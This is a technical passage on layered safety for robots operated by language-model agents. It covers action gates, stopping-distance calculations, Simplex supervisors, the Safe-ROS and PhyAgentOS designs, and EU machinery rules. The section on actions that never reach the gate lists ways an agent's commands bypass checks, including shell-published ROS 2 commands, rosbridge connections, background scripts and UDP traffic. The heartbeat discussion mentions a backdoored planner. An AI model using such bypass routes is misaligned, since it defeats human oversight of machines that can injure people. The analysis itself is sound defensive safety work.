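The strongest objection to Lee and colleagues' proposal is that middleware has no information about the task. The coordinates of stations 101 and 103 are both within the limits, so a check on speed and timing would approve either, whichever one the task requires. Lee and colleagues concede that the other layers enforce their own limits better, and that a layer the middleware cannot observe may override its policy. For example, a network interface might send large messages before small ones, regardless of the order the middleware set.

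How long each check would take is also an open question, and Lee and colleagues have not built a prototype. Some robots need 1,000 commands a second, which leaves one millisecond for each command and its check. Even in the 100-per-second example, computing and delivering each command takes up the full 10 milliseconds between commands, so a check would have to run at the same time.

Distinguishing between types of model resolves part of the dispute. Lee and colleagues say their proposal is unnecessary for a planner that works outside the robot's real-time control loop. Most language-model agents work outside that loop. The models in the ROSClaw experiments took more than a second on average to produce a call, so none could meet an 8-millisecond limit. For these agents, the authority check and the physical check can't replace each other. The authority check belongs where the user's request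 is available, and the physical check belongs close to the motors, where it covers commands from every source.

### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate cannot stop an action that bypasses it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer, and eight arrangements of gates. They tested four of the routes by running 15 prepared actions under each arrangement while a separate sensor in the operating system recorded what happened. They inferred the results for the other 11 routes from the designs.

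Toyoda and colleagues tested one arrangement that combined the agent's own permission check with a gateway, a program that inspects requests to tool servers. This combination checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, ran unchecked. The share of unchecked actions depends on which actions were chosen for the test, so it is weak evidence of how often real agents act without a check. The test measured whether a gate checked each action, but not whether the gate made the right decision.

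The tests used software agents, but several of the routes exist on robots too. An agent that can use a command line could run an ordinary ROS 2 command that publishes to `/cmd_vel`, and a gateway in front of the robot's MCP server would never receive it. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five routes avoid every gate outside the core of the operating system. One is a connection to a helper program on the same computer, and rosbridge can be such a program. Another is a background program that keeps running after the call that started it ends, so a gate may approve the launch of a script and then check none of the velocity commands the script sends.

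A gate inside the operating system covers some of these routes. Toyoda and colleagues tested one called ActPlane, which checked seven of the 15 actions and stopped one by ending the program the agent had started. It missed all seven tool calls and a message sent by UDP, a simple network protocol. The other arrangement had checked the tool calls, so the two together would have missed only the UDP message. That gap matters for robots because DDS commonly uses UDP to carry ROS 2 messages between computers.

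A gate in the operating system also has little information about what an action means, because it can identify a file or a network address but not the tool call behind it. A robot's owner can instead close the other routes by removing the agent's command-line access and using SROS 2 permissions so that only the gate's output reaches the motors.

### What changes after the check

A gate approves an action based on facts that may change before the robot moves. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres during a half-second check. If the person and the robot are heading straight towards each other and the robot is driving at 0.5 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 1.05 metres during the check.

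In the guardrail benchmark, Llama Guard and EMBGuard took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task, during which the same person would walk up to about a metre. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, long enough for the person to walk 12 metres. AgentSpec's rules took almost no time. These times cover a whole task, so the delay before a single movement could be shorter.

Checking a whole plan in advance creates a longer gap between observing the room and acting in it. If the plan takes two minutes to carry out, its last action relies on a description of the room that is two minutes old. Checking each action separately uses more recent information, but the gate may then stop the robot halfway through a task, perhaps while it is holding a pan of hot oil.

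A second, faster check just before the command goes out can catch some changes. In the Open Robotics forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, the developer of a tool called RLSOK describes such a check for the robot's configuration. In a test that used simulated hardware and sent no commands to a robot, someone replaced the approved controller with another, and the tool reported that it would block the command. The developer acknowledges that the tool does not capture the whole configuration at a single instant, so something could change while it is reading.

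Since some delay is unavoidable, the gate has to allow for it with distance. Suppose that a person walks at speed v_p, the robot drives at speed v_r, and the check and the delivery of the command take t seconds together. The gate should approve a movement towards the person only if the clear distance is at least

(v_p + v_r) × t + the robot's braking distance

If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second, a half-second delay before braking closes the gap by 1.05 metres, and the robot still needs room to stop. A delay of 7.6 seconds closes it by about 16 metres, which is longer than most rooms.

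## What still stops the machine when the software above it fails?

If an action gate crashes or approves the wrong command, the machine's own protections have to prevent harm. They respond to measured speed, force and distance, and most of them are older than language-model agents. Feng and colleagues describe the physical layer, which includes the sensors, actuators and power supply, as the last line of defence against physical harm.

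### Limits, watchdogs and stop buttons

A robot arm's controller keeps each joint within a set range, and many arms also have solid end stops that block the joint if the controller fails. A speed limit shortens the stopping distance and makes a collision less severe. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 50-kilogram robot has about 56 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 2.25 joules at 0.3 metres per second.

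A slow arm can still crush a hand, so force-limited arms estimate the contact force from motor currents or joint sensors and stop when it gets too high. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, lists limits for the force, pressure and energy of contact with the human body. An arm holding a knife can injure someone with very little force, so a force limit alone would not have prevented the harm staged in the MuTRAP demonstration.

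A watchdog, such as the half-second timeout in the ros2_control base controller, stops the robot when expected messages no longer arrive. A shorter timeout would stop the robot during brief Wi-Fi delays, but a half-second timeout lets a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travel 75 centimetres before it starts to brake. A watchdog detects only missing messages, so it won't stop the robot if a program keeps sending an old velocity.

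A protective stop is automatic. For example, a laser scanner halts the robot when it detects someone nearby, and the robot may continue once the area is clear. An emergency stop usually requires a person to press a button, and the machine stays stopped until someone resets the button and restarts the machine. The button should act directly on the machine's safety circuit. LAP lets anyone with a valid credential request an emergency stop, but the request still has to cross a network and pass through the instrument agent.

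Safety-rated controllers run these functions on hardware that checks itself for faults. A typical design has two processors that do the same calculation and stop the machine if their results differ. Engineers rate each safety function by its probability of failing dangerously per hour. Performance Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means a probability below one in a million. An ordinary computer running ROS 2 has no such rating, so a speed cap in a ROS node may fail together with the software it is supposed to limit.

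### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes with constant deceleration a. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the machine covers before braking, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The table uses a speed of 1.5 metres per second and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared.

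| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local controller | 0.05 s | 0.075 m | 0.75 m | about 0.83 m |
| Model with the fastest average response in the ROSClaw experiments | 1.3 s | 1.95 m | 0.75 m | 2.70 m |
| Agent with a two-second response | 2 s | 3.00 m | 0.75 m | 3.75 m |
| Agent whose command waits for an eight-second check | 8 s | 12.00 m | 0.75 m | 12.75 m |

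Doubling the braking deceleration cuts the stopping distance by 45% with the local controller, but by only 10% with the agent that has a two-second delay. To stop within one metre, a robot that depends on that agent could drive no faster than 0.46 metres per second, while one with the local controller could drive at about 1.65 metres per second.

The worker kneeling in the warehouse aisle was 1.5 metres from a robot travelling at 0.8 metres per second. Even if the agent had seen the worker as soon as the robot reached that speed, with a two-second response the robot would have travelled 1.81 metres before stopping. A local controller with a scanner near the floor could have stopped it in about 25 centimetres.

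The gap must also allow for a person who keeps walking towards the robot while it brakes. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the starting gap must be about 8.6 metres if the agent triggers the stop and 2.5 metres if the local controller does.

These figures assume that the model responds on time. A safety calculation must use the longest possible delay, and a cloud model has no guaranteed maximum because the network may drop the request. A faster model would shorten the average delay but still have no guaranteed maximum. A local system therefore has to make the final stop, though an agent can still slow the robot when it predicts that people will be nearby.

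### The Simplex pattern

Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets engineers use a complex controller without proving that it is safe. They pair it with a simple controller that they can verify, and a monitor switches control between the two. The simple controller doesn't have to complete the task, so it might only brake or keep a drone level.

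The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. For a robot driving towards an obstacle, it can let the complex controller continue only if the clear distance is greater than

v·(t + T) + v²/(2a)

where T is the time between checks. With the local controller's figures and a check every 0.05 seconds, the robot must start braking when an obstacle is 0.9 metres away. If the complex controller might speed up between checks, v has to be the highest speed it could reach before the next one.

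The result depends on its assumptions. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, braking takes 1.5 metres instead of 0.75, and switching at 0.9 metres is too late. A monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the complex controller may not switch at all.

The middleware proposal by Lee, Chae and Park follows this pattern by having a verified controller take over from a model that breaks its limits. With an agent, the monitor only needs to check whether the robot can still stop, without interpreting the user's request or finding out why the model chose a movement.

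### Safe-ROS in a nuclear store

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate supervisor for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, used the standard ROS 1 navigation software. The system did not use a language model, but an agent that sends a robot destinations would rely on the same kind of software.

The supervisor is a small rule-based program outside ROS that reads the LiDAR through rosbridge. Its only rule is to stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A node called `cmd_vel_interceptor` sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally forwards each velocity unchanged, but sends zero when the supervisor requests a stop.

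The researchers wrote the safety requirement in temporal logic:

G(too_close → F stopped)

F means "eventually", so the rule requires the robot to eventually stop whenever it is too close to an obstacle. A model checker explored every possible run of the supervisor's program and confirmed that each one follows this rule. A model of the interceptor is also written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proved that, in this model, a stop request always produces a zero velocity and other commands pass through unchanged.

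The proof sets no time limit, so "eventually" could mean after the collision. It also concerns the supervisor's record of the robot's state, which may be wrong. In the published code, the supervisor records the robot as stopped immediately after sending the stop signal, without checking the wheels. Similarly, `publish_once` reports "success" without checking what the robot did.

The 5-centimetre threshold is also short. A robot that decelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared and reacts in 0.05 seconds could stop within that distance only if it was travelling below about 0.32 metres per second.

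Benjumea and colleagues tested the system in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The supervisor intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation settings, but it still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

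The prototype's two systems share a computer, a LiDAR and some software, so one fault could disable both. The researchers plan to give the final version separate hardware and redundant sensors. They acknowledge that the current rule is simple enough for a hardware cut-off, but they chose a program because they want later versions to do more than stop the robot, such as leading it back to a door.

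A more serious weakness is that the interceptor forwards commands unless it receives a stop request. As the paper describes the design, if the supervisor crashed or lost its rosbridge connection, the interceptor would receive no stop request and the robot would keep driving. The interceptor could fail closed if it required a regular "all clear" message and stopped the robot whenever that message failed to arrive.

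### Layers and heartbeats in PhyAgentOS

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, describe a system that does check for missing messages. The language model can't send raw commands to the hardware. It writes a task into a shared file, and a separate program on the robot's side picks up the task and supervises it. Five layers of protection apply:

1. Before the task starts, the supervising program checks that the model, the robot and the software between them are compatible. It compares their units, coordinate frames, control rates and permitted functions, and rejects the task if they don't match.
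2. Converters translate the planned action into the robot's own format using fixed rules.
3. An action gate called SafetyGuard checks each converted command against limits on position, speed, acceleration and duration.
4. The main programs send regular signals, called heartbeats, to show that they are still running. If one goes missing, the supervising program cancels the task and ends it in a controlled way.
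5. The robot's own joint limits, collision detection, controller watchdogs and emergency stop have the final authority. They stay active even if everything above them fails.

A robot can refuse a command that the first four layers have accepted. The system stores lessons from failed tasks for the model to read later, but this process cannot change the safety limits.

A heartbeat shows only that a program is running, so a model that has misread a sign or a planner with an active backdoor can still send normal heartbeats. The supervising program also detects new tasks and updates late, because it reads the files at intervals. If it read them once a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel up to 1.5 metres before the program detected a change. Liu and colleagues plan to replace this polling with notifications, since some safety violations need a response within milliseconds.

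The PhyAgentOS paper describes three tests on real robots but gives no figures for them. One gives the system incompatible configurations, another sends commands beyond the limits, and the third measures the time from a detected violation to the motors halting. The paper's hardware table marks only six of 19 platforms as tested. The Franka arms are not among the six, although the text calls one of these arms the primary platform for manipulation. PhyAgentOS is therefore a useful example of how to arrange the layers, but the published evidence doesn't show how well they work.

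A smaller project applies the same idea to cheaper devices. Julio's Open Robotics forum post, *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, describes xZane, which its developer has run on a ROS 2 robot, a robot vacuum and a television. One layer compares each proposed action with the device's declared limits. Another reads only the sensors, and neither the model nor the rest of xZane can override it. The device's own emergency stop remains in place beneath both layers.

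Another developer replied that any such layer should publish its false alarm rate, because their own safety check went off in about 4% of harmless runs. Julio answered that the sensor layer can raise a false alarm only when something such as dust, glare or a reflection makes a sensor report a hazard that isn't there. The thread contains no measurements of how often that happens. Forged sensor data would also cause false alarms, or hide a real hazard.

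### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something fails. For a slow wheeled robot in an open room, that usually means standing still, but a drone that switches off its motors at a height of 10 metres falls for about 1.4 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 50 kilometres per hour.

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brakes the machine under power and then cuts it. Category 2 brakes the machine but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold their position. The right choice depends on what the machine is doing.

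| Situation | What may happen if the power goes off | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | It falls | Land, or fly to a clear place and land there |
| Arm holding a load | The gripper opens or the arm sags | Brake, keep the grip and lower the load |
| Humanoid or robot dog | It collapses, perhaps onto someone | Sit or kneel, then switch off the motors |
| Reactor that produces heat | The stirring and cooling stop, so the contents overheat | Stop the heater and the feed, but keep stirring and cooling |
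| Arm pressing someone against a wall | The brakes lock and the person stays trapped | Release the pressure or move back slowly |

Some of these problems have mechanical solutions. A gripper can use a spring to stay closed without power, and an arm can have brakes that engage when the power fails. A drone has no mechanical equivalent and needs power, working sensors and a flight controller until it lands. The safe response to a lost connection also depends on where the drone is. Returning to its starting point may fly it into a building, and landing immediately may put it on a road.

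Where a ground robot stops also matters. Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot that stops near a hazard isn't necessarily safe. In a nuclear store, it might stop beside a radiation source that could damage it and prevent people from retrieving it. A delivery robot that stops in front of a fire exit endangers everyone inside the building.

A designer has to choose a safe state for each situation and a way for the machine to reach it without the agent. A robot could keep a list of places where it may wait, along with routes that someone has checked in advance. More demanding safe states depend on more hardware still working. A robot that has to drive to a door needs its motors and position estimate, so it also needs a simpler fallback in case either fails.

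### What the rules require

Under ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, safety functions such as protective stops and speed monitoring must work whichever program sends the movement commands, including an agent. The new edition, published in February 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. It includes guidance from ISO/TS 15066 on robots that work beside people, and adds security requirements where an attack could affect safety. It doesn't apply to consumer robots or drones.

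IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The owner divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls the connections between them, which the standards call conduits. Four security levels describe the threat a zone must resist, from accidental misuse at level 1 to a skilled attacker with extensive resources at level 4. An agent that reads web pages and email should not be in the same zone as the safety controller, and the conduit between them should carry only a few message types. The main technical parts date from 2013 to 2020, before language-model agents operated machines, but this division works for any program that sends commands.

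Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is law and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Machines lawfully placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

Its general rules on control systems don't mention AI agents, but several of them cover an agent's commands in practice.

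| Requirement in the regulation | What it means for a machine that an agent operates |
|---|---|
| A connected or remote device must not cause a hazardous situation | The machine has to stay safe when the bridge sends a bad command |
| Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties | A manufacturer would find it hard to call a published attack unforeseeable |
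| A lost network connection must not cause a hazard, and held pieces must not fall | The machine needs a watchdog and a suitable safe state |
| Nobody may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard | An agent must not be able to raise a speed limit that protects people |
| Stop controls have priority over start controls | A new tool call must not cancel a stop |
| Using one control position excludes the others, except for stopping | Two agents should not control the machine at once, if an agent counts as a control position |
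| Emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards | A red button doesn't excuse missing speed limits or guards |

The rule that comes closest to covering AI agents applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The word "task" matters because most physical safeguards would allow the hospital robot to make a safe delivery to the wrong station. It isn't clear whether a language model with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. A system such as PhyAgentOS, which stores lessons and changes its later plans, seems closer to the description.

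The regulation also has stricter assessment procedures for self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. This category would not cover a model that only plans deliveries, because such a model has no safety function. It might cover a model such as EMBGuard if a manufacturer relied on the model to protect people and its behaviour counted as self-evolving.

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a Model Hardware Standard file may be a regulated safety component, because it can limit a robot arm's speed and angles. The file could qualify if someone sells it separately as a safety measure, since the regulation's definition includes software. But a fixed speed limit involves no machine learning, so it would not belong in the machine-learning category.

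A company that adds an agent to an existing machine can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens if the change creates a hazard the manufacturer did not plan for, and the machine then needs a new guard that requires changes to its safety control system. The regulation calls such a change a "substantial modification". An integrator who connects a bridge to a factory arm should therefore reassess the risk, even if the arm itself is unchanged.

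The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, many household appliances, and aircraft that aviation law already covers. A standard liquid handler probably wouldn't qualify for the research exemption just because a laboratory bought it.

The EU's AI Act adds no high-risk duties for machinery yet, and two accounts of its 2026 amendment differ on what comes next. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, reports that the amendment removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Act's own duties for AI in machinery still apply, but only from 2 August 2028.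 Under either account, the Machinery Regulation could apply for more than a year and a half before manufacturers must meet these AI-specific duties.
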